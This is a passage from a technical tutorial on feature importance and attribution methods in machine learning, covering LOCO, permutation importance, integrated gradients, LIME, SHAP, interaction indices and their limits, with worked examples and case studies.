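People often choose for poor reasons. Ewald and colleagues describe a study in which practitioners from industry and science picked explanation methods largely by publication year, or by whether the output matched their intuition. Their own guide starts from what the user wants to learn about the data. Take a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers, who wants to understand a disease:

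- **Which biomarkers carry information about the disease on their own?** She can compare a model trained on one biomarker with one that has no features at all. A simple test of association would also do, and needs no machine learning.
- **Which biomarker can she not leave out without predicting worse?** Conditional permutation and LOCO address this.
- **Can a particular set of other biomarkers replace this one?** Relative feature importance shuffles a feature only among records that match on the chosen set.

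We need a different score for each of these questions. In Model A, x2 alone predicts nothing, so it would score zero on the doctor's first question, but its LOCO score is 4.

The guide also gives an example in which permutation importance and LOCO rank features differently, using a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals from 731 days of records. Ewald and colleagues conclude that the features with non-zero LOCO scores contain information about rentals that the others do not, while the features at the top of the permutation ranking may only share information with useful ones. Their proof for LOCO assumes that both the original and the retrained model are the best possible, which a default random forest is unlikely to be. Drawing the same conclusion from a non-zero conditional permutation score doesn't require that assumption, but it requires correct conditional sampling.

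*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) observes that retraining usually takes more computation than conditional sampling, because predicting the outcome tends to need a more complex model than predicting one feature from the rest. Shapley methods are often slower still. As a compromise for large problems, *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* describes using total indices to screen out inactive features, then computing Shapley effects only for the rest. This screening has to drop features one at a time, because two exact copies of a feature both have a total index of zero until one is removed.

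### Confidence intervals

All these scores are estimates, and their error bars can mean different things. In *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of importance. The first is a feature's importance to one fitted model. The second is its importance to the training method, which would produce a somewhat different model from different data. The third is its importance to the ideal predictor, which an analyst can only approximate with a very strong model.

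For one fitted model, the uncertainty comes mainly from the limited number of test records. The original LOCO test, by Lei and colleagues, trains the model with and without the feature on one part of the data, then calculates how much the loss grows without the feature for each record in the other part. A standard statistical test then checks whether these differences tend to be positive. The result applies only to that training set.

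Williamson and colleagues extend LOCO to the training method. They divide the data into several parts and hold each out in turn, training on the rest with and without the feature. The average difference in performance, plus or minus about two standard errors, gives a 95% confidence interval. This interval is unreliable when a feature's true importance is zero, because the two models then perform almost identically and the usual formula understates the uncertainty. They therefore measure the two models' performance on separate parts of the data. This makes the intervals valid at zero importance, but each estimate uses less of the data.

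Burk and colleagues offer a corrected test for permutation importance that uses repeated random splits of the data. The correction is needed because the splits share training records, which makes the scores look more consistent than they are. Molnar and colleagues had recommended this test with 10 to 15 splits, while Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues advise 25, with 90% of the data used for training. Burk and colleagues also warn about testing many features at once. At the usual 5% level, testing a hundred useless features would produce about five false discoveries.

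### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

None of these intervals for a fitted model shows whether an equally accurate model would rely on different features. Suppose that x2 is an exact copy of x1, each has a variance of 1, and the label is x1 plus noise. Every model of the form w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 then makes the same prediction on every real record. The permutation importance of x1 is 2w², so it is 0 when w = 0 and 2 when w = 1, even though both models fit the data equally well.

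Fisher and colleagues therefore report a range. The analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses describe the same encounter differently, contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest reliance on the feature within that set, measured by the ratio version of permutation importance. In the example, with noise of variance 1 and w between 0 and 1, it runs from 1 to 3. If even the lower end is high, every accurate model in the class relies heavily on the feature.

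Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they studied models that predicted its scores from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. That is a weaker assumption than that a model works exactly like COMPAS, but nobody can check it without access to COMPAS. The range is also hard to compute for complex models, and in 2018 Fisher and colleagues called the problem open for neural networks.

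### The Harvard admissions regressions

The choice of features can decide the result even when everyone agrees on the type of model. Murdoch and colleagues illustrate this with *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, a lawsuit over the use of race in undergraduate admissions. Harvard's Office of Institutional Research had modelled the probability of admission with a logistic regression, in which each coefficient shifts the odds. The coefficient for being Asian and not from a low-income family was −0.418, with a p-value below 0.001. That corresponds to odds of admission about a third lower for applicants who were otherwise alike on the features in the model.

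The plaintiffs' expert built on this analysis and argued that Harvard was using race unfairly. The expert also examined more subjective factors, such as applicants' "personal ratings", which seemed to hurt Asian applicants' chances. Harvard's expert accounted for other variables and found that the effect of race was no longer significant.

Both results can be calculated correctly. A regression coefficient measures what a feature adds given the others in the model, so like a LOCO score it can shrink when another feature carries the same information. If the people who assign personal ratings are biased, adding the ratings to the regression would hide part of the effect of race. If the ratings reflect real differences between applicants, leaving them out would wrongly attribute the effect of those differences to race. A p-value can't show which is true, because it takes the list of features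 as given. Murdoch and colleagues consider both sides' analyses flawed, since a significant coefficient establishes at best an association and the dispute was about what caused the admissions decisions.

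## Feature importance for a single prediction

A feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to a single prediction. The best-known methods are the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. At the input (1, 1, 1), where Model A outputs 3, these methods can give x2 a score of 2, 1 or 0, all correctly calculated, because they measure different things.

### The gradient

The simplest score for a feature is the gradient ∂f/∂x_j, which is how fast the output changes as that feature changes. For Model A the gradients are 1, 2·x3 and 2·x2, so at (1, 1, 1) the scores are (1, 2, 2). In a neural network, one backward pass gives the gradients for every feature, so this method needs the least computation of the four. The user chooses little besides the output to explain and the units. The units matter because the gradient per year of age is twelve times the gradient per month.

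Gradient scores have no meaningful total (here they sum to 5, while the output is 3). They can also be zero for a feature that has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

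### Integrated gradients

To avoid this problem, Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point:

1. Choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image.
2. Take evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to the real input x.
3. Compute the gradient at each point and average the results for each feature.
4. Multiply each feature's average by the distance it moved, x_j − x′_j.

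As a formula, the score is

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

with α running from 0 to 1. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero for the second half. The average of 1/2 times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. For Model A with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the gradient along the path is (1, 2α, 2α), so the scores are (1, 1, 1). They add up to the output at x minus the output at the baseline, as integrated gradients always do.

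Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the sum and add steps if it is off. Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. But, as with the fixed-baseline Shapley value, a feature that equals its baseline scores zero, so black pixels score zero when the baseline is a black image. In Model A, changing the baseline to (−1, −1, −1) changes the scores to (2, 0, 0), because the product x2·x3 equals 1 at both ends of the path and so contributes nothing to the difference in output.

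The straight-line path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Averages over several paths also satisfy their axioms, and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline is one such average. The two methods can give different scores. For the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give x1 all the credit, because x1 is smaller all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

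They also used the method to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. Several atoms received identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms, because the network was not fully combining the information about atoms and their bonds.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on models that have no useful gradients, such as decision trees. It fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input:

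1. Describe the input in parts that people can recognize, such as the words in an email or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of copies with random parts switched off, and run the model on each.
3. Give each copy z a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using at most K parts. Its coefficients are the scores.

The linear model g minimizes the weighted squared error, Σ weight(z) · (f(z) − g(z))². The user has to choose the parts, the distance measure, the width σ, the limit K and the number of copies. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from a large image network took about 10 minutes.

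If we use all eight of Model A's inputs as the copies and weight them equally, the best linear fit is x1, with scores of (1, 0, 0). The effects of x2 and x3 cancel out, as they do in the partial dependence plots. The line predicts 1 at (1, 1, 1), where the model gives 3. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the line fits, which would show the user here that it fits poorly.

Changing the width σ can make x2 look almost irrelevant or almost twice as important as x1. Suppose each feature that differs from (1, 1, 1) multiplies a copy's weight by r. The scores are then (1, 2m, 2m), where m = (1 − r)/(1 + r). They approach (1, 0, 0) as r approaches 1, equal (1, 1, 1) at r = 1/3, and approach the gradient, (1, 2, 2), as r approaches zero.

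LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them did not expose the problem.

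### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley values of the prediction game described earlier. For Model A at (1, 1, 1), x1 always adds 1, while x2 adds 2 if x3 is already known and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. The same holds for x3, with the roles of x2 and x3 swapped. The scores (1, 1, 1) add up to the output minus the average output, 3 − 0 = 3.

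Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's can compute these values if it uses particular weights. With M features, a copy that keeps s of them gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The formula gives infinite weight to the copies that keep all the features or none, so the fitted line must match the real prediction and the average one exactly. This version, Kernel SHAP, removes LIME's choice of width. The user still has to choose how to fill in missing features, which background records to draw on and how many of the 2^M sets of features to sample.

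### The fast version for trees

For decision trees, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed how to compute the values exactly without listing every set. An older method followed the input down the tree and credited each feature with the change in the expected output at its split. Their example shows why a single order is not enough. A tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with all four combinations equally common, so the expected risk is 20. If the tree splits on fever first, the older method gives fever 20 points and cough 40 for a patient with both symptoms. If 10 points of risk are then added for anyone with a cough, the tree splits on cough first. Fever now gets 40 points and cough 25, so the score for cough falls even though the model relies on it more. SHAP gives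 each symptom 30 points in the first tree, and gives cough 35 and fever 30 in the second.

Tree SHAP handles a missing feature by following both branches at its split, weighted by the share of training records that went each way. For every leaf, it tracks what fraction of the feature sets of each size would reach that leaf. This makes computing time proportional to T·L·D² instead of T·L·2^M, for M features and T trees with up to L leaves and depth D. Explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

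A newer version uses another formula for the Shapley value. It takes the average amount that feature i adds when each other feature is known with probability p, then averages that amount over all p from 0 to 1. For x2 in Model A, the first average is 2p and the second is 1. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, found that eight well-chosen values of p are enough in practice, even for deep trees. On 12 benchmarks, their method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on an ordinary processor, and the popular tree library XGBoost has adopted it.

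The training counts stored in a tree only roughly approximate the data, and Wettenstein and colleagues note that two trees with identical outputs can receive different explanations. Filling in left-out features from an explicit set of background records avoids this, but used to be slow. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) explained 3 million predictions against 5 million background records in 162 seconds, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. Speed is therefore becoming a weaker reason to use the stored counts.

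### Four methods, one prediction

| Method and setting | Scores at (1, 1, 1) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 2, 2 | How fast does the output change if this feature moves slightly? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | How much of the change from the baseline came from this feature, moving all features together? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (−1, −1, −1) | 2, 0, 0 | The same, from a different starting point |
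| LIME, all eight inputs weighted equally | 1, 0, 0 | What is this feature's slope in the best straight-line summary of the model? |
| SHAP | 1, 1, 1 | How much does learning this feature's value move the expected output, averaged over orders? |

Changing x2 from +1 to −1 would lower the output by 4. None of these scores measures that effect, but a user can find it by changing x2 and running the model again.

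### Maps that survive random weights

For images, people usually display the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the highest-scoring pixels. If the map outlines the object convincingly, the outline might still come from the image rather than from anything the network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

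Plain gradient maps changed as the layers were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed much the same even after the higher layers had become random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing is weak evidence in its favour, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

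### Disagreement between explanations

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks to measure how often they agree about the same prediction. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation. Model A shows that low agreement doesn't prove any of the methods wrong. But it does mean that a single ranking may reflect the analyst's choice of method.

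The same method can also give different results for models that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify electrocardiograms and differed only in their random training seed. Their attributions had an average correlation of just 0.52. The paper treats this as a violation of the principle that equivalent models should get equal attributions, but networks with similar accuracy aren't necessarily equivalent, and some of the variation may reflect real differences in what they learned. Either way, a doctor shouldn't treat one network's attributions as a discovery about the heart.

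Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% used the scores as evidence about the data itself. They then simulated data with known relationships and checked whether the scores recovered the direction and relative strength of each feature's effect. The scores often looked right on average but were sometimes badly wrong, even for accurate models. Correlation between features was the data property that contributed most to these errors. The most useful warning sign was disagreement between the scores from equally accurate models.

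Importance scores can mislead readers looking for causes, even when the scores describe the model perfectly. Suppose a blood test's reading is the true level plus a machine error, and a second feature records that error. A good model subtracts the error from the reading. The model therefore needs the error feature, even though it has no statistical association with the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP for giving suppressors importance. This is a serious problem for someone looking for causes of the disease, but a score of zero would misinform someone who wants to know which features the model uses.

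Developers can also build models to mislead these scores, changing the explanations almost at will while leaving the predictions nearly the same.

### The impossibility theorem

The table above suggests that users should match the method to their question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024, prove that for one common kind of question, SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing. The question is how the model would respond if one feature moved within some range around its current value. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and an auditor might ask whether the model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem has four premises:

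1. **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
2. **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
3. **A baseline that reaches further out.** Some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one such record can be enough.
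4. **A flexible class of models.** The model could have any behaviour within the range, combined with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose the user has a rule for deciding from a feature's score whether the model's output rises or falls with that feature. The theorem shows that, across all the models the fourth premise allows, the rule's lowest rate of correctly detecting a fall is no higher than its highest rate of false alarms when the output rises, so its worst-case performance is no better than a coin flip's.

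The proof is easiest with one feature. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at x minus the baseline average. Two models can both give 1 at x while one is rising there and the other is falling. By changing each model outside the range, we can make both averages 0. Both models then get a score of 1, so the score doesn't distinguish the rising model from the falling one. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a feature must get the same score as before when the model uses only that feature. The argument doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient doesn't depend on the model's behaviour far from x, but the gradient is reliable only for very small changes.

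The theorem is about worst cases, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training might never produce such models, so they also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then moved single features up and down by 10% of their range to see how the model actually behaved. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test, both at telling which direction would raise the output and at finding the features the model was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. The networks were small, so these results may not carry over to every model, but they show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed examples.

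*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that it is unsurprising for a linear summary to fail on a highly non-linear model. It separately proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. The paper is right that the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues offers no better kind of score, but it overstates how complex the models need to be, since the theorem's counterexamples have only a few linear pieces.

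Another possible reply is that SHAP was never meant to answer this question. It divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and the theorem doesn't show that this division is wrong. But this reply doesn't defend the way people use SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, which is the inference the theorem undermines.

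They advise defining the question and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a model responds to a watermark, for example, one can change the watermark many times and look at the outputs. For ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response larger than 1% more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for narrow questions.

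### A high score that cannot change the decision

Many models produce a score that is used to make a yes-or-no decision, and a feature can change the score a lot without affecting the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example with three features that are each 0 or 1. The score is A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3, and the decision is yes if the score is at least 1. When all three features are 1, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. A3 has the highest Shapley value, but it can never change the decision, because it adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is 1, and either of those is already enough for a yes.

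Computing Shapley values for the decision itself, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, solves the problem in this case but not in general. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct another model in which a feature's contributions to the decision cancel out across the orders in which features can be added. The feature's Shapley value is zero, yet changing that feature alone turns a yes into a no.

They prefer counterfactual explanations. Each is a set of features that would change the decision if replaced by other values, with no smaller subset that would also change it. To compare the two approaches, they trained a model on data from 71,938 loans and simulated a lender that refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, changing either the loan amount or the income to the average would have reversed the decision. When they lowered the limit by 2.5 percentage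 points, the applicant needed to change both. With only these two features in the explanation, the Shapley values for the decision were 1/2 for each feature in both cases, so the applicant couldn't have learned from them whether one change was enough.

Counterfactual explanations also depend on choices, such as which values replace the original features. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues used values typical of similar applicants instead of the overall average, the loan amount no longer appeared in the explanations and low income became the main reason for refusal.

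### Words and passages as features

For language models, the features are usually words, sentences or whole passages of the input. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) applied Shapley values to FinBERT, a 2019 model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. FinBERT scored a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter at about 0.94, and a neutral baseline sentence about a financial statement for the year at about −0.04. The method attributed 0.95 of the 0.98 difference to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter". Chen and Guo prefer it to integrated gradients because there is no natural halfway point between two words. The user still has to choose a neutral replacement for each phrase.

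Unlike FinBERT, which always gives the same number for the same sentence, chatbots and other text-generating systems usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, adapt Shapley values to these systems. They run the model on prompts that contain only some of the passages and measure how similar each answer is to the answer to the full prompt. A passage's score is the average amount by which adding it increases the similarity. A high score means the passage influenced the answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

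Randomness in a model's answers breaks some of the Shapley value's guarantees. The scores normally add up because each set of passages appears in the calculation once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. They no longer cancel if the model answers the same prompt differently the second time. Naudot and colleagues point out that a passage still gets a score of zero if adding it never changes the measured result. But when answers are random, even an irrelevant passage will usually seem to change the result.

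Storing the first answer for each set and reusing it restores the guarantees, so the scores add up. The scores are still random, because a fresh run would store different answers and could rank the passages differently. Averaging several answers for each set makes the scores more stable but requires more calls to the model.

Even ten passages form 1,024 sets, so the number of calls is already a problem. Removing one passage at a time needs only 11 calls, but two passages that state the same fact could then both score zero, as copied features do under LOCO. As a compromise, Naudot and colleagues also try computing Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring passages while keeping the rest of the prompt in place. With ten passages and a window of three, this takes at most 64 calls. The scores no longer have to add up, and two passages that contribute equally can get different scores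 because of where they appear in the prompt.

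## Interaction effects between features

SHAP gives all three features of Model A a score of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1), although x1 acts on its own and x2 matters only through its product with x3. A feature attribution has one number per feature, so it can't show this difference. An interaction effect is the part of a model's output that features produce together, beyond what each contributes alone.

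### Subtracting the lower-order effects

The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance) does this subtraction for every set of features. It writes the model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction effect for each pair, each triple and so on:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

To find the effect of a set S, we take the restricted model F_S, in which only the features in S are known, and subtract the effects of all the smaller sets inside S:

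f_S(x) = F_S(x) − Σ f_T(x), summed over all T strictly inside S

For Model A this gives:

| Known features S | Restricted model F_S | Effect f_S |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | x1 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | x1 | 0 |
| x2, x3 | 2·x2·x3 | 2·x2·x3 |
| all three | x1 + 2·x2·x3 | 0 |

The only interaction is 2·x2·x3. When the features are independent, the variances of the effects add up to the variance of the output.

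The table's values are computed by filling in unknown features from the data. Using a fixed baseline instead can give a very different split, as formulas from Fumagalli and colleagues show. From a baseline of (−1, −1, −1), moving x2 alone to +1 lowers Model A's output by 4, and so does moving x3 alone. Moving both leaves their product, and therefore the output, unchanged. The two main effects are therefore −4 each and the interaction is +8, whereas the table gives 0, 0 and 2 at the same input.

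### Correlation and the choice of scale

Interaction is a property of the model, unlike correlation, which is a property of the data. In Model A, x2 and x3 interact even though they are independent. In the earlier copied-feature example, x1 and x2 are perfectly correlated because x2 is an exact copy of x1, but they don't interact because f = x1 uses only x1.

Conditional filling-in confuses interactions in the model with correlations between features. In the copied-feature example, at a record where both features equal 1, the restricted model is 1 whether we know x1, x2 or both, so the interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Marginal filling-in gives 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same result for linear models in general, where the interaction between correlated features is zero under marginal filling-in but usually not under conditional filling-in. A negative value like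 the −1 above means that the features carry overlapping information, which may be useful to know, but we can't infer anything about the model's formula from it.

An interaction can also appear or vanish when we change the scale of the output. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for patients with neither of two risk factors, 25% for those with exactly one, and 50% for those with both. On the probability scale, the interaction is 50 − 25 − 25 + 10 = 10 percentage points. But the odds are 1/9, 1/3 and 1, so each factor triples them, and on the log-odds scale the effects simply add. If the risk with one factor were 30% instead, the effects would add on the probability scale, and the log-odds would have an interaction of about −0.5.

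Neither scale is the correct one, so a report of an interaction should state the scale used. But rescaling can't remove every interaction. In Model A, raising x2 raises the output when x3 is +1 and lowers it when x3 is −1, so no rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs can make the two effects equal.

### Interactions across a dataset

The best-known dataset-level measure is the H-statistic, from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It compares the partial dependence of the model on two features together with its partial dependence on each one. With all three functions shifted to have a mean of zero,

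H²_jk = Σ [PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k]² / Σ PD_jk²

where both sums run over the records. The result is the share of the joint function's variance that the two separate functions don't explain. For x2 and x3 in Model A, the joint function is 2·x2·x3 and the separate ones are flat, so H² is 1. For x1 and x2, the joint function is just x1, so H² is 0. Another version measures how far one feature interacts with all the others combined. For x2 it is 4/5, because the product accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance.

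Because H² is a ratio, a high value doesn't mean the interaction matters much. In the model 100·x1 + 0.01·x2·x3, x2 and x3 still have an H² of 1. Friedman and Popescu advise testing for interactions only among features already known to matter.

Fitted models also pick up interactions by chance, so even a high H² needs to be compared with values from data without interactions. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes how Friedman and Popescu suggest doing this: generating artificial datasets that contain no interactions, fitting the same kind of model to each, and computing H² for each fit. An interaction is credible if its H² on the real data is well above these values.

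We can check for interactions visually with individual conditional expectation curves. If a feature has no interactions, its curves for different records differ only in height, so they coincide once we shift each to a mean of zero. In Model A, the shifted curves for x1 coincide, but those for x2 don't, because some rise and others fall. When we split the records by the value of x3, the shifted x2 curves within each group coincide, which identifies x3 as the feature that interacts with x2. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) mentions work by Herbinger and colleagues that looks for such regions of the data.

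### Iterative random forests

Checking every pair is feasible for a few dozen features, but biologists often suspect that four or five molecules act together. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, look for larger combinations along the paths of decision trees:

1. Train a random forest and measure each feature's importance. Train another in which important features are more likely to be candidates for each split, and repeat several times.
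2. For every record and tree, list the features on the path that the record follows. Draw records at random from one class and keep only the features that all their lists share. Combinations that often survive are candidate interactions.
3. Repeat the search on 10 to 30 random resamples of the data. A combination's stability score is the share of resamples in which it reappears.

The search takes about as much computation for large combinations of features as for small ones. In simulations with up to 2,500 features, the method often recovered the full rule behind the labels as its most stable result, even when the rule involved as many as eight features. An ordinary random forest rarely led to combinations of more than two features, though both methods predicted about equally well.

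Two features can share a decision path without interacting in the functional ANOVA sense. To approximate x1 + x2, a tree has to split on both features along the same path, although the function has no interaction. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* likewise warns that a rule with several features may reflect only the main effects of correlated features. Two results partly address this problem. Behr, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Boolean interaction recovery from tree ensemble obtained via random forests*, give theoretical support for the method when the true relationship consists of rules that apply only when all their conditions hold. Sanchez and Yu report that a later version of the method controlled false positives on simulated genetic data with purely additive effects.

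Basu and colleagues applied the method to 7,809 stretches of fruit-fly DNA to predict which ones were active enhancers (sequences that help switch genes on) in the early embryo. The features included measurements of how strongly 23 proteins bind to each stretch. Twenty pairs of proteins had stability scores above 0.5, and earlier research had reported physical interactions between the proteins in 80% of these pairs. This is the 80% accuracy that Murdoch and colleagues cite.

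The 80% comes from existing literature rather than new experiments. Biologists have studied these proteins intensively, so the figure would be more informative alongside the share of randomly chosen pairs that have a reported interaction. Most of the larger combinations were new. In one, the share of active enhancers stayed below about 10% when the protein Krüppel was scarce, whatever the levels of two other proteins, Giant and Zelda. The share reached 60% when all three were abundant.

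A later version of iterative random forests also records whether a feature's value is high or low at each split, which separates proteins that activate a gene from those that repress it. *Signed iterative random forests to identify enhancer-associated transcription factor binding* (2018) reports that the method recovered every link in a known network of fly genes, with the correct sign.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, provide stronger evidence because they tested the method's results in the laboratory. To find genes that jointly affect the thickening of heart muscle, they used a version of the method for weak signals to predict the mass of the heart's left ventricle from genetic variants. Sanchez and Yu report more than a billion candidate interactions. Biologists reviewed the top results mixed with mid-ranked and random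 ones, without knowing which were which.

The researchers then silenced genes in heart-muscle cells grown from human stem cells and measured the cells. The experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that the method suggested, and showed that CCDC141, TTN and IGF1R affect cell enlargement non-additively. With only five tests, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

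### Interactions in a single prediction

For one prediction, the basic measure is the discrete derivative. With v(T) for the restricted model's output when the features in T are known, the interaction of i and j in the presence of T is

Δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The interaction effect between features i and j is what they jointly add, minus what each adds separately. For x2 and x3 in Model A at (1, 1, 1), it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 when nothing else is known, and 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 when x1 is known. For larger sets of features, the formula sums v over all subsets with alternating signs.

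When T is empty, the discrete derivative equals the functional ANOVA effect at that input. We call this the pure effect. The Shapley value splits each pure effect equally among the features involved, which is why SHAP gave x2 and x3 scores of 1 each.

The discrete derivative usually depends on T, and the Shapley interaction index averages it over all T:

I(S) = Σ [ |T|! · (d − |T| − |S|)! / (d − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ_S(T)

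For Model A the average is 2, and the variants of the index agree. They disagree when the model contains interactions larger than the ones the user wants to report. Take a model that outputs 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise, and suppose we report only single features and pairs. The one real effect, a three-way interaction of 1, then has to go somewhere:

| Index, up to pairs | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
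|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three indices satisfy versions of the additivity, symmetry and dummy axioms. The Shapley interaction index also satisfies a consistency rule that links the scores of larger sets to those of smaller ones. But its scores don't add up to the output, as the total of 2.5 shows, so users can't read them as shares of the prediction.

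Shapley–Taylor requires the scores to add up. It keeps the pure value of every effect below the maximum size and divides larger interactions among sets of the maximum size. In the example, single features correctly get zero because none has an effect alone.

Faith-Shap's scores also add up to the total, and they give the best approximation of v by terms up to the chosen size. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines Faith-Shap as a weighted regression over all sets of features, with weights that come from the Shapley value. In the example, its squared error is half that of Shapley–Taylor, but it gives each single feature a score of −1/6, which doesn't correspond to anything the feature does by itself. Faith-Shap is useful for predicting how the model responds to missing features, while Shapley–Taylor's scores for small sets are easier to interpret.

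For neural networks, Integrated Hessians use second derivatives instead of feature removal. The integrated-gradients score for a feature is itself a function of the input, so the same method can divide it among the features again. With a baseline of zero, the score for x2 in Model A is x2·x3. Applying integrated gradients to this product at (1, 1, 1) gives 1/2 to x2 and 1/2 to x3. For two different features the general formula is

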